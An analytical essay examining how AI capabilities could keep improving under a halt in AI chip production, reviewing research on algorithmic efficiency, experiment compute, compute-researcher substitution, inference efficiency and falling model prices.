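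These figures come from very small models, all with fewer than 30 million weights. The LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, Anson Ho objects that the dependence on scale might change with scale. The total is also sensitive to small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, though the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. Better settings might also improve the LSTM's slope, since few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs for large runs.

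The paper includes no experiments on data and leaves out post-training and everything invented after 2023. The figures here come from its November 2026 revision. In a summary of the first version, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, gives the scale-dependent share as 91% at a budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

One error, though, probably makes the reconstruction understate how much of the historical progress depended on scale. It uses a constant 2× gain for mixture of experts, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the gain kept rising with compute.

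The general finding is that a few inventions account for most of the gain and help more in larger runs. This is more reliable than the 88% figure because an experiment supports it and it holds under large changes in the assumptions, while the 88% depends on a long extrapolation.

### Gains that do not need larger runs

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides inventions into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until runs are large. Layer normalisation, an early form of the normalisation step, is compute-independent. It sped up the small networks of 2016, and developers still use it or a close relative. The transformer is compute-dependent because it compares every token with every other, which takes too much compute to be worthwhile in small models. Earlier research had found LSTMs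 more efficient at small sizes. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's efficiency gain at 20× to 50×, based on the translation results in the original transformer paper.

The researchers tested several inventions on two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, built with nanoGPT, a simple program for training language models. In the smaller model, layer normalisation improved efficiency 1.8× and a newer encoding of word order improved it 1.9×. Combined with FlashAttention, a faster way of computing the transformer's comparisons that saves hardly any FLOP, these two improved it 3.5×. Two compute-dependent changes reduced the smaller model's efficiency to 0.5× and 0.7× of its original level, but left the larger model's nearly unchanged.

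Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models could keep improving even if the world's total compute were frozen. Their experiments give that claim only modest support. A compute-independent gain should hold steady as models grow, but the combined gain fell from 3.5× in the smaller model to 1.8× in the larger. The reported gain for sparse attention, a compute-dependent change, is also inconsistent with the losses in the same table. The table gives a gain of 0.96× in the larger model, but the loss with sparse attention was clearly lower than without it, which means a gain above 1× by the paper's definition.

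Henry Josephson thinks the compute-independent gains are comparatively small. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent inventions. This is a rough judgement from published research, not a measurement.

The public speed-training competition that Gundlach analysed in 2026 is closer to a test of fixed scale, because the eight H100s and the target loss never change. *Aster* (2026), a paper about an AI system that took part, reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to 95 seconds, a speedup of about 28 times. Gundlach found that nearly all of the improvement came from using fewer FLOP. An idea developed at a tiny scale can also work at a large one. Muon, a new rule for updating weights, came out of the competition, and the developers of the large Chinese model Kimi K2 later used it in training.

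But most of the ideas came from elsewhere. METR (2026) grouped the records by where the idea behind each came from. Of the 31× total speedup, imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented for the competition only 1.6. During a production halt, a leading laboratory could borrow less because few others would be working at its scale.

Training data is the other source of efficiency gains when training runs stay the same size. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* held compute at 10^19 FLOP and found that moving from 2019 to 2025 datasets improved efficiency 12×, while moving from 2019 to 2025 model designs improved it 3.7×. Together they improved it by about 1.6× a year, or roughly 15× over the six years, which is less than the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give.

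That yearly rate does not apply directly to the largest models. Runs this small would miss most of the benefit of a new scale-dependent method, so 1.6× a year may be too low for a large laboratory. Gains from data may instead be smaller for large models, which would make the rate too high. Small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, but large ones can learn from almost any text, and strict filtering leaves too little to train them on. Forethought cites research which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

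### Frozen scale and reduced scale

Under a production halt, developers could still train at the sizes they had already reached, so they would keep every efficiency gain those sizes had made possible, including the gain from the transformer. They would miss only the gains that require larger runs.

Suppose developers had had enough chips in 2012 for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but could never exceed that. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer would have made training 352× more efficient as soon as developers adopted it, instead of gradually as runs grew. The change in scaling rule would have contributed another 3.7× in 2022, and by 2023 the total gain would have reached the same 3,360× or so. If a law had instead limited every run to 10^16 FLOP, the total might have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of hardware improvement.

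So freezing runs at a large size would stop the gradual gains between inventions without reducing the value of the next invention. Further efficiency gains would then depend on how often someone found a method as important as the transformer, and such methods are rare. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues count as independent of scale improved efficiency 2.6× by 2023, or about 1.2× a year over the six years after the transformer arrived, excluding gains from data or post-training.

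Forethought gives a reason to expect more improvement. Different methods may become useful at different scales, and researchers have had little time to explore those that work only in today's largest runs. A halt would give researchers years to look for these methods at a fixed scale. But such methods are hard to recognise in small tests, so finding them would take a lot of compute.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can gain without a larger cluster. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which US export controls kept from buying the best chips, trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on faster chips to train Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. Josephson presents this as an example of progress under frozen compute and notes that the most important methods DeepSeek used, such as mixture of experts, work best at scale. The elevenfold difference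 probably exaggerates the contribution of better methods, because the figures cover only the final runs, some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, and Llama 3.1-405B used a lot of compute for its performance.

A low cap on the size of training runs would set AI development back more than a production halt would. In the invented example, cutting the largest run from 10^21 to 10^18 FLOP reduces physical compute a thousandfold and shrinks the new method's gain from 100× to 10×. To match the largest run, the old method would need 10^23 FLOP before the cap and 10^19 after it, a ten-thousandfold reduction. Future inventions that depend on scale would also help less under the cap, and researchers would find it harder to notice them.

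Some gains might disappear. Forethought points to evidence that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the training behind recent reasoning models, works poorly on small models. The method strengthens whatever leads to a correct answer, so a model that almost never gets one has little to learn from. Nobody has measured how large a model must be for this kind of training to work well, so it is unclear how low a cap on training runs would have to be to prevent these gains.

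Forethought concludes that under a cap on training runs, required compute would fall more slowly than the usual estimate of threefold a year, so the cap would last longer than its designers feared. Its example is a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10^24 FLOP. The conclusion applies only partly to a production halt, which would leave the largest runs at their current size.

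Inventions that help mainly in huge training runs do little for a developer with a few hundred chips. Small developers' efficiency should therefore rise more slowly than measurements of the largest models imply, which makes small clusters somewhat less worrying. Distillation weakens this reassurance, because it lets a small developer copy some of what a large model has learned.

The most reasonable guess for the leading laboratories seems to be a yearly efficiency gain between the 1.6× measured in small, fixed-size experiments and the headline 3× to 6×. The lower figure leaves out post-training and most of the value of inventions that help most at large scale, and the higher figures include some gains that came from more compute rather than better algorithms.

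### A year of progress with little growth in training compute

In the year before February 2026, models improved with little growth in training compute. This suggests that most progress did not need larger runs, since models would otherwise have improved slowly. Ho attributes the improvement more to better data than to methods that depend on scale, though he allows that better data could itself help more in larger runs.

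OpenAI's models complicate that observation. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months its gains came from post-training, particularly from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning compute, while pre-training did not grow.

This growth can be hard to see in a run's total compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold makes the whole run only about 9% larger. The year Ho describes is therefore good evidence that capabilities can rise without much larger runs, but weaker evidence that they can rise without any part of training using more compute.

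A developer could do the same during a production halt, but not for long. The next tenfold increase would make reinforcement learning as large as pre-training and nearly double the run's size, and the one after that would make the run about eleven times its original size. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, as pre-training does. Ho cites a 2025 study in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms made the training curves steeper, so their advantage grew with compute.

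The year also differed from a halt because chip makers kept delivering new hardware. Companies could give reinforcement learning more chips without taking them from anything else. With a fixed stock, each additional chip for reinforcement learning would have to come from pre-training, serving customers or the experiments that produce better methods.

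## How much compute does research on algorithms need?

A halt to chip production could also slow research on algorithms. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, and they often need many trials before they trust the result. Experiment compute is the compute they use for these tests, rather than for the final training run or for serving customers.

AI companies spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that about a tenth of this paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went on trial runs of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies,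 MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research and development compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. These figures are rough shares of spending. The experiments' share of FLOP is probably somewhat smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

### Inventing a method and validating it

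A small team can often invent a method on a few chips, but validating it at scale takes many more. A company about to commit a huge cluster to a final run has to know whether the method still helps at that size, and it can't reliably infer this from small models. For example, the combined gain that Sanderson and colleagues measured roughly halved when they doubled the size of the model.

Small tests can also make a good idea look useless. Josephson cites multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that reduces its memory needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so the benefit was hard to see. It became valuable as models grew and memory ran short. A laboratory that could run only small tests would have had good reason to drop it.

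People disagree about how large an experiment has to be. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and notes that algorithms have kept improving even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed, since the leading laboratories' small experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is probably enough to show which methods will work at scale. Both accept that a company can learn a lot about a method without a full-sized run.

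### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop methods that later proved useful. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those the two models inherited from their predecessors. For each one, he added up the estimated FLOP used to train every model in the original research paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where he could.

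The totals vary widely. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Multi-token prediction, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, almost ten thousand times as much.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Nearly all of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, for example by dividing a model among many chips in a better way. The output is mathematically identical, so nobody has to train a whole model to check it. Testing such a method can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. The developers of PTD-P, one of these methods, used chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

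Among the other innovations, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14× a year (1.44 to 2.76). Hardware speed per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips cannot account for all of this growth.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. About half would have been, if no project could have used more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more hardware than eight H100s. Both caps are very low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

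The result for eight H100s is weaker than the one for GPT-2 because only 23 of the 36 entries include a hardware figure. Only one of the seven innovations that took more than 10^23 FLOP includes that figure. At 40% of their rated speed, eight H100s would need about a year to perform 10^23 FLOP, and almost four years to repeat the experiments behind multi-token prediction. With complete data, the hardware cap would probably have excluded somewhat more than half of the list, though researchers could have developed some of the excluded methods more slowly.

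The count also gives every innovation the same weight, although Gundlach and colleagues credited the transformer with most of the historical gain in efficiency and the Chinchilla rule with a smaller part. The original transformer work fits easily under both caps, but the Chinchilla study took about 10^23 FLOP, far more than training GPT-2 did. How much of the gain a cap would have prevented therefore depends on which half of the list it excluded, and Barnett leaves that question to future work.

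### What the count leaves out

Barnett's totals understate the compute that went into these innovations. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research on which each innovation built, and most of the later work in which other teams checked that a method still helped in larger models. Such checks can take more compute than the original research. The work that introduced fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek later used another 8.6 × 10^22 to validate the method for itself, in one of the few such checks on the list.

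On the other hand, researchers at the leading laboratories had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and keep the same chips running for longer. They might also turn to methods that need less compute to develop. They could therefore have managed with less compute than they used when it was plentiful.

A more basic objection is that most of these innovations would never have been made if compute had stayed constant. Each paper describes a success that researchers reached partly because trial and error had become cheap. If every trial had cost twice as much, they would not have attempted some of them. They would have tried other ideas only on tiny models, where the results would have persuaded nobody. If modest experiments had been enough, the rapid progress of the 2010s should have started earlier, before graduate students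 could afford the chips.

This is a good reason not to read Barnett's count as a forecast. The objection applies less strongly to a production halt than to a freeze at, say, 2011 hardware, because researchers would keep today's chips and lose only the experiments that further growth in compute would have made possible. But unlike a limit on large training runs, a halt would also make small experiments more expensive by causing a shortage of chips, especially for universities and start-ups that rent their hardware.

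### DeepSeek-V3 under export controls

DeepSeek is an imperfect natural experiment in doing research with scarce chips. Under US export controls, it trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower links between chips. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. To finish in 90 days, DeepSeek's run would have needed about 1,300 chips and Meta's about 14,000.

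These figures leave out the experiments that came before the final runs. If DeepSeek divided its spending as MiniMax and Z.ai did, its total for research and development would have been four to eight times the final run, or about 12 to 23 million chip-hours. Barnett's list gives a lower bound on the compute DeepSeek used for experiments. The published experiments behind its five DeepSeek entries add up to about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% of the H800's rated speed, this is roughly 380,000 chip-hours, or a seventh of the final run, not counting any failed runs.

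DeepSeek also saved compute by borrowing ideas. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from other organisations, which had also run the unsuccessful experiments. But a follower still has to run experiments to find out which ideas work in its own models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final runs, although both can learn from the leaders.

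The two companies also used different data. Unlike a production halt, the export controls only restricted which chips DeepSeek could buy, and factories kept making chips.

In 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an obvious interest in criticising export controls, but the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai support his claim to some extent. Both companies had small budgets and still used most of their research compute for something other than final runs. DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a company can approach the frontier with far fewer chips for the final run, but much weaker evidence that it can do the research with few chips.

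### Replacing chips with researchers

A company that cannot buy more chips can still hire more researchers or use AI systems as researchers. They could design experiments more carefully and discard bad ideas before testing them. But if every promising idea eventually has to pass a large test, extra researchers would mostly increase the number of ideas waiting for chips.

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function. A simple one for AI research is

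R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers, all measured relative to a starting value of 1. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. It is easier to interpret when converted to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits R. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L).

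Suppose that a production halt fixes K at 1 and the company keeps adding researchers:

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× the researchers | Effort with 100× | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3× | 30× | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | Unlimited |
| 0.83 (complements) | 2.8× | 6× | 32× |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The 32× ceiling comes from an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. With ten times the researchers, an elasticity of 0.83 gives nearly the same result as an elasticity of 1, so it is hard to tell the two apart using data on ordinary hiring. The difference matters only when labour grows enormously, as it might if AI systems could do the work.

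Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) from the compute and staffing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The more easily compute replaces researchers, the more a company should raise its compute per employee in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose about sixfold for every doubling of wages relative to the price of compute, which suggests that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

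They then tried a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its latest models. Such experiments became more expensive, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. With this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

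Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers weak complements. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks, but every check relied on the same assumption about research compute.

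*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Tadepalli accepts that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of the model.

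In the second version, the number of large experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the size of its final training run. A production halt would stop both from growing, so the company could still run as many near-full-sized tests each year as before. A halt would harm research less than the word "complements" suggests, because the company would no longer need ever larger experiments to keep up with its own models. But the company would gain little from hiring.

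### Experiment compute during a halt

A production halt would leave the leading companies with far more compute for experiments than Barnett's caps would. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute outside its final training runs. At a typical price of $2 per chip-hour, that was enough to rent about 250,000 H100s for a year, about 30,000 times the eight-chip cap.

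OpenAI's budget has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives a projection of about $9 billion for its research and development compute in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its total compute budget for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A halt now would therefore probably freeze experiment compute at several times its 2024 level.

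But experiment compute would stop growing. Barnett projected that by 2028 the typical innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A company with 250,000 H100s for research could run 250 such projects at once. If the hardware used for each project kept growing 2.14× a year, the company could run only about 12 at once after four years. That is probably too pessimistic, since researchers used larger experiments partly because they had more chips and were preparing for larger models, and under a halt neither the number of chips nor the size of models would keep growing.

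Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, provide numbers for a rough estimate of what the lost growth would cost. As a baseline they set the elasticity at 1 and give compute two-thirds of the weight, which is about its share of research spending:

R = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

In the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×. By this formula, its research effort grew 3.7^(2/3) × 2.3^(1/3), or about 3.2× a year. If compute were frozen and staff kept growing at the same rate, research effort would grow only 2.3^(1/3), or about 1.3× a year.

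Efficiency gains would slow gradually. Just after a halt, a company would have the same researchers and chips as before and could find improvements at the same rate. Gains would slow later, as good ideas became harder to find and research effort no longer grew fast enough to compensate. Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency was rising about 3× a year while research effort grew about 3.2×. If the same relationship held, efficiency would eventually rise only about 1.3× a year. The decline could take a few years or many, depending on how quickly ideas become harder to find, and estimates of that are very uncertain.

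## How much more work could existing chips do when running models?

Companies can also get more from a fixed stock of chips by reducing the compute needed to run trained models. They could then run more copies of a model at once or let each copy work longer on a problem. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough compute to run about 7 million AI workers. If engineers halved the compute each worker needs, the same chips could run about 14 million.

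More efficient inference also speeds up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Generating those attempts is inference, so if each attempt takes half as much computation, the same chips can produce twice as many.

### How the savings work

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the weights from memory and performs about two operations with each weight. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, or about 600 in the time it takes to read a weight in the usual 16-bit format. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time when it serves a single user. Much of the work on making inference cheaper aims to reduce this idle time.

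With batching, a chip serves many users together, reading each weight once and applying it to every request in the batch. By the figures above, an H100 could handle almost 300 requests at a time before arithmetic became the limit, but it usually runs out of memory first.

A chip's memory runs out because the model stores some intermediate results for every token in a conversation, to avoid recomputing them each time it writes a new token. This cache grows with the length of the conversation. A transformer compares tokens through many parallel "attention heads", and in the original design each head had its own stored results. If groups of eight heads share one set, the cache shrinks eightfold. An early version, in which all the heads shared one set, made models perform worse. Later designs recovered most of the loss and kept the cache small, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress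 (v2)*.

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by using only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. All 671 billion still have to fit in memory, and different requests in a batch use different weights, so these models save much less memory than arithmetic. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that they were often the cheapest open models for reaching high benchmark scores, while ordinary models were cheaper for low scores. They do not attribute this to the design alone, because mixture-of-experts models also tend to be newer.

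Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so rounding loses some accuracy. Engineers limit this loss by giving each small group of weights its own scaling factor.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking four tokens takes little longer than writing one, because the chip reads the weights only once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then writes the next token itself. If it accepts each token with a probability of 80%, a four-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. Speculative decoding and batching both use idle arithmetic circuits, so a chip that already serves large batches gains less from drafting, and the two speedups can't just be multiplied together.

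### From 16-bit to 4-bit weights

The figures in the table are for a model with 70 billion weights running on two H100s, which together have 160 GB of memory and can read it at 6.7 terabytes per second. Each conversation is about 8,000 tokens long and needs 2.5 GB of cache. The figures leave out the time the chips spend exchanging data and the memory they need for other purposes.

| | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
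|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Memory left for conversations | 20 GB | 125 GB |
| Conversations at once | 8 | 50 |
| Time to read the full memory | 24 milliseconds | 24 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for each user | 42 | 42 |
| Tokens per second in total | About 335 | About 2,090 |

With 4-bit weights, the same two chips do about six times as much work without making any user wait longer. The gain exceeds the fourfold cut in weight size because the 16-bit weights had nearly filled the memory. If a company spread the model over eight chips, it could run 200 conversations with 16-bit weights and 242 with 4-bit ones, a gain of about 20%. Quantization therefore helps owners of a few chips more than large companies, which can spread their models over many chips.

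This saving is also limited. Byrnes points out that quantization cannot go below one bit. He guesses that engineers working on a fixed set of hardware could make a hasty first version up to 20 times more efficient, and a version already tuned for many months perhaps three times more efficient. Leading companies already use all five methods, so their remaining gain at the start of a production halt would be closer to the lower figure.

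A halt would free engineers from retuning their software for a new generation of chips every year or two, so they could spend longer improving it for existing ones. But they would also get no further help from new hardware, such as faster number formats. An H100, for example, can store 4-bit weights but has to convert them to a larger format before multiplying, so the smaller format saves memory but not arithmetic. Nvidia's newer chips multiply 4-bit numbers directly.

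### How fast prices have fallen

Companies rarely publish how many tokens they get from each chip, so researchers mostly study prices. For six benchmarks, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match a given score. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. When only data from January 2024 onwards were used, the median was 200. The data end in early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which use far more tokens.

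Gundlach and colleagues counted those extra tokens by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price at the time. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3× a year between April 2024 and November 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7× a year on competition mathematics problems. They put the overall fall at 5× to 10× a year. On a software engineering test, the cost fell 4.7× a year, but with only 13 data points, the 90% interval runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

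The cost fell much faster for high scores, by 31× a year in the top band of GPQA scores compared with 1.7× in the lowest. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a later Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman (summarised in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*), found that the cost of a given score fell about 13× a year from 2023, averaged over five benchmarks. In its main example, OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of GPQA questions correctly at $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at $0.0004 a question. The report also found a similar pattern over time, with costs falling by 66% a quarter (about 75× a year) when a model first reached a score, but by only 32% a quarter (about 5× a year) two years later.

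The slowdown could matter during a production halt. If the best models improved more slowly, fewer new levels of capability would appear, and more of the existing ones would be in the later, slower phase.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower decline using a different method. It estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks, then used a regression to track the price per token of equal capability across the whole market. That price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7×, from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%), but did not fall from January to July 2026. Models already on sale became only 7% cheaper a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

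These results are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest suitable model, while Zhu averages over all models. But even in Zhu's data, the lowest price per token among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only 37% a year. Leaving out six benchmarks suspected of contamination reduces Zhu's estimated fall for all models to roughly 30% a year.

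Price per token can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens, so price per completed task would be a better measure. Zhu could not establish whether the price per task had fallen, and all the intervals for it include both a rise and a fall. Zhu reported a per-task result in the paper's first version but withdrew it in the current one, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 that had been applied to every earlier month. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, so they cannot confirm or refute the 13× figure.

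| Estimate | Period | Price measured | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | To early 2025 | Cheapest token at a given score | 9–900×, median 50× |
| Emberson and Roodman | From 2023 | Cheapest answer at a given score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Running a benchmark at a given score | 5–10× |
| The same, without hardware and competition | 2024–2025 | The same, open models only | About 3× |
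| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Token at equal capability, whole market | 1.7× |
| The same, per task | 2025–2026 | Completed task at equal capability | Not established |

### Why a lower price is not the same as higher efficiency

What a customer pays depends on more than how much work a chip can do:

price per task = tokens per task × (cost of a chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour) × markup

Under a production halt, companies could get more work from existing chips only by using fewer tokens per task or processing more tokens per chip-hour. If a provider cut its markup, its customers would pay less, but its chips would do no more work. Prices could even rise while efficiency improved, because a chip shortage would make each chip-hour more expensive.

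The number of tokens a task takes and the cost of each token can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that by December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The token count fell almost ninefold, but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

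Competition has probably lowered prices too. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes part of the decline to price wars among providers with spare capacity, some of whom sold below the cost of serving requests. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. This would explain the fast early declines, but they did not test it.

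To isolate efficiency, Gundlach and colleagues used only models with openly available weights. Anyone with chips can offer these models, so providers have little room for a markup. The researchers then divided the yearly fall in prices by the yearly fall in hardware costs. This left an efficiency gain of about 3× a year, with 90% intervals of 1.5× to 6.8× for science and 1.4× to 7.9× for mathematics. The gain is close to older estimates for training efficiency.

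Neither correction is exact. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but the source they cite reports a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Using that figure would leave about 3.5× a year. Hosts of open models also took part in the price wars, so subsidies may still account for some of the decline. The choice of models matters more. When all open models are included, not just those with the best score for their price, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2× a year, even before the hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers optimise for other things, such as speed.

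Byrnes accepts the 3× rate but thinks distillation explains most of it. Another reason, according to the investment firm a16z, is that developers train small models on far more text than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. This uses more compute in training but less for every later answer. During a halt, the extra training would take chips away from other training runs.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that existing chips running models of today's capability would at first triple their output each year. This growth rate would probably fall as the engineering gains approached their limits and the small models had less to copy.

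### Longer reasoning on the same chips

A developer can also get better answers from a model, without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer. The model writes out steps, checks them and tries other approaches before it answers. Each doubling of inference compute raises test scores by roughly the same amount until they approach the maximum. At the end of 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

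Some of the recent progress in AI came from spending more in this way. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress in test scores with and without adjusting for the cost of running each test. Among the models with the best score for their price, adjusting for cost lowered the measured rate of progress by about half on science questions, but by only 15% to 20% in mathematics and software engineering. They suggest that reinforcement learning contributed more in those two subjects, since it can improve a model without making each answer longer.

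The cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3× to 18× a year over the same period. The range is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each test. This rise is consistent with the fall in the price of a given score. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as much inference, the record costs 10 times as much.

Redwood Research disputes the idea that rising costs will hold AI back. It finds that costs are rising because models are doing longer tasks, and that leading models still cost only about 3% as much as a person doing the same work, on tasks they succeed at half the time. If so, customers would have good reason to keep paying for longer reasoning. But with a fixed number of chips, longer reasoning for one user would leave less capacity for others.

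The two H100s with 4-bit weights can run 50 conversations at once and write 8,000 tokens for each in a little over three minutes, so they finish about 22,600 tasks a day. If each task needs 32,000 tokens instead, its cache grows from 2.5 GB to 10 GB, and only 12 conversations fit in memory. Each task then takes a little over 12 minutes, and the chips finish about 1,400 a day. Using four times as many tokens per task cuts the number of tasks finished by a factor of 16, because each task takes four times as long and only about a quarter as many can run at once.

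With 100,000 such chips, a company would go from about 1.1 billion tasks a day to about 70 million. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the company would need about two and a half years to return to 1.1 billion. A more compact cache would reduce the loss, since more long conversations would fit in memory.

Reinforcement learning involves the same trade-off. As developers train models on longer tasks, each attempt uses more tokens, so the same chips produce fewer attempts. Gundlach and colleagues expect this to make training rounds slower and more expensive.

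However, a company could limit ordinary customers to short answers and reserve long reasoning for its most valuable work. In the example, a tenth of the chips could still complete about 7 million long tasks a day, so the shortage would affect customers well before it affected the company's own research.

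## How much of the existing hardware could be joined in one training run?

Less than 1% of today's AI chips could complete the largest known training run in three months. Developers could therefore keep enlarging their runs for some time after a production halt by taking chips from other work, if chips in different places can train one model together.

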